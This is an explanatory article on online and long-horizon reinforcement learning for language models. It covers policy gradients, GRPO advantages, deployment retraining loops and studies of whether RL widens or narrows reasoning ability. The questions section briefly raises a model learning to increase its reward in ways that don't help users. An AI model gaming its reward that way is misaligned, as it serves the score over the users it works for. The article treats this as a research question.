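# Long-Horizon Online Reinforcement Learning and Deployment-Based Updates for Language Models

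## What are online training, long horizons and deployment-based updates?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task and making high-scoring attempts more likely. AI companies apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, after those models have learned to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. The training is *online* when the attempts come from the model in its current state rather than from an archive. Some companies also use attempts from the released product. They turn records of its use into training data, update the model, and release it to the same users. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has repeated this cycle as often as every five hours.

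People use "long-horizon" to describe long tasks, long training runs, and many cycles of release and retraining. It is easy to mistake evidence about one of these for evidence about another.

### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This makes the model a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. It is usually written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces output $y$ when the prompt is $x$. The weights are the billions of numbers inside the model, and training changes them.

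*Supervised fine-tuning* is the simplest way to deliberately change a policy. Developers collect demonstrations, each a prompt with a good response, and train the model to imitate them by adjusting the weights so that every token of the response becomes more probable given the text before it. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than five hundred works, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) point out that good demonstrations are hard to obtain in quantity, and that training on rewards removes the need for them. Developers must then be able to recognise a good answer, which for many problems is much easier than writing one.

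Training on rewards starts with *rollouts*, which are complete attempts at a task, from the prompt to the final result. For a mathematics question, a rollout is the written reasoning and the answer. For a coding agent, a model that can run commands and edit files, it may include hundreds of tool calls and their outputs. Each rollout then gets a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. A *verifiable reward* comes from an ordinary program instead, which for code can run tests. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a reward of 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. This rule is easy to run and its results are hard to dispute, but it ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess earns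 the same reward as a sound derivation.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the resulting loop. The policy generates completions to a batch of prompts, the scorer rates them, an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights, and the adjusted policy completes the next batch. Training may repeat this over thousands or millions of batches.

### How a score changes the weights

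A score is a single number, and the model has billions of weights. The basic recipe for getting from one to the other is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out for much smaller networks. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average reward that the policy earns. Its gradient, the direction in which to move the weights so that $J$ rises fastest, is

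$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\right]$$

The last factor is the direction of change in the weights that makes the output $y$ more probable. It is multiplied by the reward $R$ minus a baseline $b$, which is roughly the reward expected on that prompt. The update moves the weights in that direction if the rollout's reward is above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it is below, in proportion to the gap. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over prompts and over rollouts that the policy itself produces.

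The logarithm lets us estimate the gradient of the average reward from samples. Average reward is a sum over every output the model could write, with each output's reward weighted by its probability, and there are too many outputs to enumerate. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the sum can be rewritten as another probability-weighted average, which a few dozen samples can estimate. The formula doesn't require the gradient of the reward or an explanation of why a rollout received its score, so $R$ can come from a test suite, a person's rating or a user's decision to keep a piece of code.

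Williams proved that the average update never points against the direction of increasing expected reward. Individual updates are noisy, and subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward reduces the noise. Suppose two answers earn 10 and 11. Without a baseline, the update strongly favours whichever answer was sampled. With a baseline of 10.5, it makes the first answer slightly less likely if that one was sampled, or the second slightly more likely if that one was. Subtracting $b$ does not bias the update, because the probabilities always sum to 1, so the term containing $b$ averages to zero.

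Two features of Williams's 1992 analysis matter for long tasks and live products. When an episode has many steps and one reward at the end, Williams multiplies that reward by the sum of the contributions from all the steps, so every step of a successful episode gets the same credit, including detours and mistakes. He also assumes that the environment draws inputs and rewards from fixed distributions. A mathematics dataset satisfies this assumption, but a product's users may not, since they can change what they ask for and what they will tolerate in response to earlier versions of the model.

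### The group-relative advantage

Training methods differ a great deal in how they choose the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind much early work on RLHF, trains another large network to predict the future reward at each token. This network takes up memory and is difficult to train well. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model, does without it. The software samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and measures each one against the others:

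$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$A_i$ is the *advantage* of rollout $i$, and it replaces $R - b$ in the REINFORCE formula. Suppose the model attempts a problem four times and scores 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25, so the correct rollout differs from the mean by 0.75 and each of the others by −0.25. The squared differences add up to 0.75; dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.433. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives the correct rollout an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct rollout with weight 1.73 and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three with weight 0.58.

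These figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026) notes for GRPO in general. Statisticians often divide by one less than the number of samples, which here gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5. With a fixed group size, the choice rescales all advantages by the same factor, so its effect is a small change in the size of the training step.

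If all four rollouts had failed, or all four had succeeded, every difference would be zero and the prompt would contribute nothing. A model trained using GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward therefore learns only from problems that it solves some of the time, which affects whether GRPO can teach it anything new. Rare successes count heavily, because when a fraction $p$ of the group is correct, each correct rollout gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. This is 1 when half succeed, 1.73 when a quarter do, and 7.9 when one in 64 does. Lambert describes this as a bias towards prompts on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. One variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by the standard deviation and would score the example at +0.75 and −0.25. This removes the bias, but it also gives less weight to the one correct answer to a very hard problem, which is arguably the most instructive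 rollout in the batch.

### On-policy and off-policy data

The REINFORCE formula averages over rollouts from the current policy, which are called *on-policy* data. After a single update, the rollouts still in memory come from a slightly older policy, so they are *off-policy*. Rollouts from a different model and answers written by people are also off-policy.

Training is seldom perfectly on-policy. Lambert gives two common reasons. Developers take several update steps on each batch because rollouts take a lot of compute to generate, and large systems generate rollouts on one set of machines while training on another, so the two copies of the weights come to differ. The standard correction multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. If the current policy is half as likely to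 produce a token, that token's contribution is halved. These ratios can become very large or very small, so PPO and GRPO limit their effect by clipping them to a narrow band around 1.

Data from a released product can be on-policy or off-policy. A conversation is on-policy for the model version that took part in it. If the company trains that same version on a batch of these conversations, the first update is on-policy. If it has already shipped a newer version, or pools a year of logs, the data are off-policy to a degree that depends on how much the model has changed.

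Supervised fine-tuning can come close to reinforcement learning. Suppose developers sample rollouts from a model, discard the incorrect ones and fine-tune the model on the rest. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proved in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that the resulting update points in the same direction as a REINFORCE update with a reward of 1 for valid rollouts and 0 for invalid ones. With no baseline, a reward of 0 removes the term for a failed rollout, and a reward of 1 leaves $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the fine-tuning update. In the example of four rollouts, the weights would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, whereas GRPO's are +1.73 and three of −0.58, so the model learns to repeat its success but isn't pushed away from its failures. The equivalence still holds when the training set includes valid rollouts from older versions of the model, but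 those rollouts are weighted by the probability ratios just described.

The labels "supervised" and "reinforcement" are less informative than where the data came from and how they were selected. If users publish the outputs that worked and discard the rest, a developer who fine-tunes on the published outputs is optimising a reward that nobody explicitly defined.

### Three meanings of "long horizon"

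The *task horizon* is the number of steps or tokens in one rollout before the outcome is known. The Interconnects newsletter essay *What comes next with reinforcement learning* gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens for a typical answer in mathematics or coding training in 2025, and 1 million to 100 million for the tasks people hoped to train on next. A long task horizon makes credit hard to assign. If a coding agent works through 200 steps and the tests then fail, the score alone does not identify the step that went wrong. Some formulations also discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward at the 200th step counts for only about 14% of its value at the start. Language-model training usually sets the factor to 1, which avoids this shrinkage but does not make credit easier to assign.

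The *training horizon* is the number of rounds of sampling and updating in one training run. It can be long even when every task is short. For example, a developer could run ten thousand rounds on one-line arithmetic problems. Each round samples from a policy that earlier rounds have improved, so over a long run the policy may begin to occasionally solve problems that no rollout solved before, and those successes provide a learning signal.

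Another horizon is the number of *generations*. A *deployment loop* is the cycle of releasing a model, collecting data from its use, retraining it and releasing the result. Corrêa and colleagues call the starting model generation 0 and the model after $n$ cycles generation $n$. Again, the other horizons may be short even when this one is long. For example, a company could release twelve generations in a year, each after an hour of fine-tuning on single replies.

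The three can be hard to tell apart in practice. Interconnects predicted that longer training runs would start to look like learning from use, because a company can take a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the middle of a run, add preference and safety training, and release it. Customers would see the model improve every few weeks, but the improvement need not come from their use of it, so frequent releases are not evidence that deployment data help.

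### Two meanings of "single-step"

The natural contrast to long-horizon training is "single-step" training, and this term is ambiguous as well.

"Long horizon" can describe the task. Zhang and colleagues define older language-model reinforcement learning as a decision problem with horizon $T = 1$, in which the model sees a prompt, gives one response and receives one score. Agent training has $T > 1$. The model acts, the environment changes in ways the model cannot fully predict or observe, and the model acts again. Rewards may arrive at the end or along the way, for instance when an intermediate test passes.

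It can also describe training that optimises the model once on a fixed dataset. Direct preference optimisation, for example, uses stored pairs of answers to train the model to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one. In the basic method, the model generates no new answers during training.

Zhang and colleagues contrast single responses and fixed preference data with multi-step tasks in changing environments, which groups multi-step tasks with online training. Each can occur without the other. Ordinary GRPO on mathematics problems scores isolated responses but draws new ones every round, so the training is online but the task is single-step. Fine-tuning once on a stored collection of 200-step coding sessions is offline training on multi-step tasks. An experiment that compares multi-step online training with single-response offline training changes both the task length and the training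 method, so a gain could come from either.

The number of steps in a task depends on what counts as a step. Lambert notes that many RLHF implementations treat a whole completion as one action, which makes a 50,000-token proof a single step. Another convention counts each token as a step, so the same proof has 50,000. *Agent-R1* (2025), a software framework for training agents, counts each round of interaction with the environment, so a session with forty tool calls has about forty steps. *RL in Name Only* (2025) argues that the usual set-up for reasoning models is sequential in name only and reduces to a contextual bandit, a problem in which an agent sees a situation, makes one choice and receives a reward. This argument has some merit, because the logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. When every token shares one undiscounted reward, treating each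 token as an action therefore produces the same REINFORCE update as treating the whole answer as one action. Token counts alone don't distinguish a long answer from a long agent task, in which the environment provides new information partway through or partial rewards before the end.

### What can change after release

A released system can change with use through retraining or in other ways. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) classifies these changes by what adapts. It starts with the *frozen* system, whose response to a given input has the same probabilities for every user on every day, and then distinguishes three levels of *continual learning*.

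| Level | What changes | How long it lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | – | A model that answers each query independently |
| In-context (CL1) | The text the model is currently working from | Until the session ends | A chatbot that takes up a correction made earlier in the conversation |
| Storage-based (CL2) | An external store that the system writes to and reads from | Across sessions | Memory features in chatbots; files of instructions that an agent keeps for itself |
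| Parameter-based (CL3) | The weights, or other parameters of the system | Across sessions | Further training on experience from use |

Formally, they write the system's output as a draw from $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$, where $x$ is the input and $z_{s,t}$ is the system's internal state after turn $t$ of session $s$. In a frozen system, $z_{s,t}$ never changes. Otherwise, it depends on everything that has happened so far, so the same question can get a different answer next month. A product may combine two or all three levels.

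When a user corrects a chatbot's tone, the effect on the rest of the conversation is much the same whether the correction is held in the session, a memory file or the shared weights. A correction held only in the session is lost when the session ends. One in a memory file persists for that user, who can often read and delete it. One trained into the shared weights may change the model's behaviour for millions of other people and on unrelated subjects, and no one can locate and delete it as they could an entry in a file. From here on, the main subject is changes to the weights, which are also the kind that REINFORCE and GRPO make.

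Deployment loops only partly fit Pacchiardi and colleagues' category, which covers systems that adapt continuously and on their own and excludes new versions released by a provider and one-off fine-tuning. By that standard, a company that retrains on user data every quarter and ships the result is not doing continual learning, whereas an automatic loop that updates a shared model every few hours plausibly is. For studying deployment loops, it is more convenient to define continual learning as any lasting change to a system's weights or stored memory made from experience after release. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) takes a similarly broad view and describes each method by when the learning happens, where the new ability is stored and what drives the update. In a deployment loop, the learning happens after release, the new ability is stored in the weights, and a score or filter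 derived from use drives the update.

### The questions at issue

The central question is what longer training and longer tasks add. Reinforcement learning raises scores on reasoning problems, but it could do so by teaching a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or by making it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If a model needs long training runs to learn to solve new problems, it is unclear whether the tasks must also be long or whether skill at short ones carries over. It is also unclear what repeatedly retraining a deployed model on its own output adds over training on one good fixed dataset, since each generation learns partly from the previous one's mistakes and habits.

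Training on feedback from real users raises other questions. A company has to convert edits, complaints and abandoned sessions into a numerical reward, and keep training stable while the product is running. What happens when the model learns to increase the reward in ways that don't help users? Do old skills and safety training hold up as well after ten updates as after one? And since test results apply only to the version tested, what evidence would be enough to justify releasing the next one?

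## Does more reinforcement learning teach reasoning the model did not already have?

If a model's accuracy with one attempt per problem rises from 20% to 40% after training, it may have learned to solve new problems or become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. To distinguish these, researchers allow many attempts per problem and compare the trained model with its *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning.

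### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the average, over its problems, of the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is close to 1 for any problem the model solves at least 2% of the time. To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of $k$-attempt subsets that contain a correct attempt.

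Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a benchmark has one easy problem, which the base model solves in 30% of attempts, and one hard problem, which it solves in 2%. The base model's pass@1 is 16% and its pass@256 is 99.7%. After training, the model solves the easy problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the hard one. Pass@1 rises to 45%, and pass@256 falls to 50%.

The figure that matters depends on how the model is used. Someone asking a chatbot a question usually reads one answer, while a mathematician with a proof-checking program can run thousands of attempts and keep one that passes.

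### The evidence that training sharpens existing ability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (8B) and Qwen2.5 models from 7B to 32B. Most of the trained versions came from other groups, which had used GRPO and rewarded only correct answers. Both versions of each model received the same prompt, without worked examples, and made up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

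The trained models solved more problems with one attempt per problem ($k=1$), but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32B base model's solve rate at $k=128$ was about 9 percentage points higher than the trained model's.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7B model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others as training went on:

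| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the gain in accuracy and lowered pass@256 by 0.8 points. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by another 4.4. The early drop was small enough to depend on the algorithm. In a comparison of six algorithms, pass@256 ranged from 67.0 to 69.7, and three matched or slightly exceeded the base model.

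Because 256 attempts allow lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. In a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had answered 25 such questions correctly and had at least one sound derivation for 24 of them. They also compared which problems each model could solve. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, the base model solved 23. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In about fifty consecutive programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed.

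In a further test on only two problems, the base model gave the trained model's solutions probabilities as high as those of its own most typical solutions, which suggests that it could have produced them. By contrast, a 7B model trained on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every $k$. Training on a stronger model's outputs is called *distillation*.

The main opposing result comes from ProRL, a longer run described in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). ProRL trained a 1.5B model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies beyond the base model's. Yue and colleagues had stopped at 450 steps and left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake its base model. But ProRL also used several techniques to keep the policy varied and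 stable, including periodic resets, so the longer training may not explain the difference.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in runs of the same length. They trained a 14B Qwen model and a 12B Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps of GRPO. On mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 usually rose and pass@1024 usually fell. On BoxNet, a planning task, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured is therefore common but not inevitable, and large gains in coverage tend to appear where the base model rarely succeeds.

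### Why training reduces variety

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 60% of its attempts, by geometry in 30%, and fails in the other 10%. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.9. In the simplest kind of policy, which keeps one adjustable score per option, the expected REINFORCE update to an option's score is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. Algebra gains 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and geometry gains 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Both methods earn the same reward, but algebra's score rises twice as much because the model uses it twice as often, so its lead grows. If only geometry works on another problem, and the preference for algebra carries over to it, the model becomes less likely to solve that problem.

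Researchers call this loss of variety *diversity collapse*. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) analysed it mathematically in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, using a simplified version of planning on a graph. They showed that supervised fine-tuning can learn false rules from items that merely tend to occur together in the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning reaches correct plans mainly through exploration, in which the policy tries paths and learns which work.

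Policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and GRPO, lose diversity as they train, and the loss persists after the model reaches perfect accuracy. Q-learning, which estimates the eventual reward of each possible step, preserves diversity and can learn from off-policy data, although a badly designed reward biases its estimates. Wang and colleagues saw the same behaviour in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. Their proofs show that the algorithm alone can cause the loss of diversity, but not how severe the loss will be in a large language model.

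Training for too long on problems the model has nearly mastered makes the collapse worse. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train a 7B model for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The share of problems the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

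They also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolved. Total pass@256 can therefore fall despite real gains, which weakens the inference that Yue and colleagues drew from such a fall. Some of the change in both directions is due to chance, since a model with a 0.5% success rate on a problem will fail all 256 attempts about 28% of the time.

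Two theoretical papers examine when this happens. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) distinguishes easy prompts, where concentrating on one good answer helps, from prompts at the edge of the model's ability, where it needs variety. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives a limit on how many times the pass@k curves of a base model and its trained version can cross. Its subtitle claims that every pass@1 gain comes with a pass@k loss. If that claim is meant to apply to whole benchmarks, it is hard to reconcile with BoxNet, where Qwen improved at both 1 and 1,024 attempts.

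### When every attempt fails

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every rollout in the group fails, because all the advantages are then zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problems that most need a new idea are the most likely to produce such groups.

If each rollout independently succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ rollouts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, a group of 8 fails entirely with probability $0.99^8$, or about 92%. A group of 256 fails entirely about 8% of the time, but uses 32 times as many rollouts.

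A long run also gives the model more attempts at each problem. Twenty passes with eight rollouts per problem make 160 attempts, which give an 80% chance of at least one success if the model's success rate is 1%, but only a 1.6% chance if it is 0.01%. Long training therefore helps with problems the model rarely solves, but does little for those it almost never solves, unless practice on other problems raises their success rate first.

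Showing that a model can never solve a problem is also hard. Cai and colleagues calculate that a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The model may therefore be able to solve some problems "beyond the boundary" about once in a hundred attempts.

When every answer in a group fails, subtracting the group's average reward gives each answer an advantage of zero. Other forms of reinforcement learning avoid this. Chen and colleagues gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and did not subtract the average. Training on a group of failures then lowers the probability of each wrong answer, which leaves more probability for other answers. When they updated the model only on groups with no successes, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

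A fuller method that favours such problems raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of thirty. On three other benchmarks the gain was 0.4 points or less, so there the method mainly prevented a decline. A model that learns from failure alone learns only what to avoid and still has to find a solution by itself.

### Adding a few worked solutions

Cai and colleagues proposed supplying some solutions from outside. They tested five models of 7B or 8B from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, and trained each through three rounds of a curriculum. Each round had three stages:

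1. The model attempted 1,948 mathematics problems up to 256 times each, with three random seeds. The attempt on which it first succeeded determined a problem's difficulty, from "easy" (the first attempt) through "frontier" (attempts 33 to 256) to "beyond" (no success).
2. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of the frontier and beyond problems, and the student learned from them by supervised fine-tuning.
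3. The student then trained with ordinary GRPO on a range of difficulties, chosen so that enough problems still produced some successes.

The table gives pass@256 averaged over the 2024 AIME, the 2025 AIME and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | Base (%) | Ordinary training (%) | Curriculum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
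| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |
| Average change from base | – | −0.5 | +9.8 |

Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which a base model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models could solve 226 of these. The total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, because the trained models failed in 38 cases that the base models had solved.

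The −0.5 for ordinary training is an average of very different results, including a 15-point drop for the Llama model and a 14-point gain for Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary training beat the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks, with 36.7% against 33.3% on the 2025 AIME and 96.4% against 94.8% on MATH500. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so some of the gaps amount to one or two problems.

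It is unclear how much of the gain came from the teacher, because Cai and colleagues report no run that used its solutions without reinforcement learning, or the curriculum without its solutions. They also do not name the teacher. Distillation alone widened coverage in Yue and colleagues' comparison, so the teacher could explain much of the improvement. But each student saw only 60 to 103 solutions in total, far fewer than distillation normally uses.

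The solutions may also have taught the model how to format its answers. The teacher's instructions required a final answer in a box, the format automatic graders commonly look for. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for reasoning, scored only 15.2% on MATH500 with one attempt, against 49.8% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Missing boxes or answers cut off at a length limit could explain such a low score. Chen and colleagues found that a more lenient rule about where the answer appears raised their own base model's scores on every benchmark. Part of the curriculum's gain could therefore come from putting answers in a form the grader can read.

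*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment with better controls. Training began with two solved examples in half of the prompts, and that share was gradually reduced to zero. The task was to write programs in Q, a language for financial databases that is rare in training data. With one attempt per problem, a 7B model solved 0.4% of the test problems when it saw examples but had no reinforcement learning, 5.0% after ordinary GRPO, and 26.3% after GRPO with the temporary examples. Neither the examples nor the reinforcement learning could explain the result alone. The examples made early successes more likely, and training then reinforced those successes.

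The examples still came from outside the model. The Q examples were verified programs, and GPT-5.2 wrote the example reasoning for a set of puzzle tasks. With RLOO, another policy-gradient algorithm, the examples improved performance on three puzzle tasks but worsened it on two.

### Is the reasoning itself new?

A model can solve a new problem without a new kind of reasoning, so Cheng and colleagues looked for new kinds directly. For each of 240 questions, they sampled 16 solutions from the Qwen base model and 16 from its trained version. A language model then grouped the solutions by strategy, or "route", counting exhaustive search and algebraic reduction, for example, as different routes. The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 in the trained model, but 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a route that did not appear in the base model's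 16.

On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, whereas 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search, which is much faster. Training may have taught the model this strategy, but 16 samples are too few to be sure, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also prove that shifting probability among existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k, so a higher pass@k does not necessarily mean that the model has learned a new strategy.

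The question is difficult partly because it is unclear what counts as "new" reasoning. A base model gives some probability to every possible text, so in principle it could write any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would succeed if the number of attempts, $k$, were astronomically large. The practical question is whether training makes a solution appear within a few hundred attempts when the base model would need impractically many. The BoxNet results and Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that it sometimes does.

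A model may become more accurate without relying on its written reasoning at all. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a 3B model's reasoning short at different points and measured how much its answer changed. In 19 of 40 tasks, the answer depended less on the reasoning after reinforcement learning than before. On tasks where this dependence ended up very low, training the model to answer without reasoning gave similar accuracy. A small amount of supervised training on good reasoning before reinforcement learning made the answer depend more on the written steps.

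### Fixed, refreshed and fully online data

The GRPO experiments above drew fresh rollouts throughout training. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how fresh the data need to be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and varied how often the machines generating answers received the latest weights. AlpacaEval is an automated test of helpfulness in which another model judges the answers.

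| Source of training answers | MATH500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO, fixed set from the starting model | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, fully online | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO, fully online | 58.1 | 75.2 |

The fixed dataset produced roughly half of the available gain, and periodic refreshing produced nearly all of it. On mathematics, the refreshed and fully online runs differ by little more than the margin of error. The data must be refreshed as the policy changes, but they can lag behind it by as many as 100 updates. This is encouraging for a company that retrains in batches, although improvement across deployments also depends on what users supply. The mathematics scores are averages for single attempts, so they do not show whether fresh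 data widen the range of problems a model can solve.

Later work agrees that moderately stale data are usable. Khatri and colleagues let training run up to eight updates ahead of the machines generating rollouts, and chose that setting as the best they tested. Data much older than this are harder to reuse. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that stored solutions fit the policy less and less well as it changes. Its method instead keeps a previously trained model, which replaces individual tokens where its predictions differ strongly from the current policy's, so the old experience applies to whatever the current policy is writing.

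### Does more compute reach a plateau?

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They modelled the score $R$ after an amount of compute $C$ as an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

The score starts at $R_0$ and approaches a ceiling $A$ as compute increases. The model makes half of the gain by the time compute reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8B model's training, and its extrapolation closely matched the next 50,000. The run lasted 7,400 steps, more than three times as many as ProRL's.

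The ceiling depended on the model and on the details of training. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, as did larger batches. A larger model that uses 17 billion parameters at a time outperformed the 8B model using a sixth of the training compute. Many other choices mainly changed how fast the score approached the ceiling. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) draws the same distinction and adds that a benchmark gain may also come from a change in what the benchmark measures.

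This ceiling applies to average accuracy, a form of pass@1, on unseen problems from the same collection as the training problems. Average accuracy can rise smoothly towards the ceiling while pass@256 falls, as happened in Yue and colleagues' 450-step run.

A plateau is difficult to detect before training reaches it. Cheng and colleagues fitted their first 200 steps with Khatri and colleagues' curve and with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which rises by the same amount with each doubling of compute and has no ceiling. Both fitted almost equally well. When training continued to step 350, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and programming levelled off. Cheng and colleagues also cite Meta's report on its Muse Spark model, in which training scores rose along a similar line.

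### From small models to the frontier

Frontier models solved open mathematical problems in 2026, including some famous ones, with no written solutions to copy. The limits measured on 8B models therefore do not apply to the whole field. Most of the small-model experiments also used far less reinforcement learning than the leading companies do. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute from OpenAI's o1 reasoning model to its successor, o3.

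These successes do not show whether reinforcement learning taught the models new reasoning, because frontier systems also have stronger pretraining (the initial stage of learning to predict text), can use tools, and can make many attempts. If a model finds a crucial step of a proof once in ten thousand tries, it can prove the theorem without any change to its weights, given enough attempts and a reliable proof checker. To separate these contributions, a laboratory would have to train versions of the same model with one training stage weakened or left out, and test them with the same number of attempts.

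*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) provides the closest evidence on how pretraining and reinforcement learning combine. Models that predicted text better after pretraining scored higher on reasoning after reinforcement learning, and this relationship became more regular with more reinforcement learning. It was weaker when the models had received only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. This suggests that some of what models learn in pretraining does not show up in test scores until reinforcement learning makes them use it reliably.

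## Must a model train on long tasks to become good at them?

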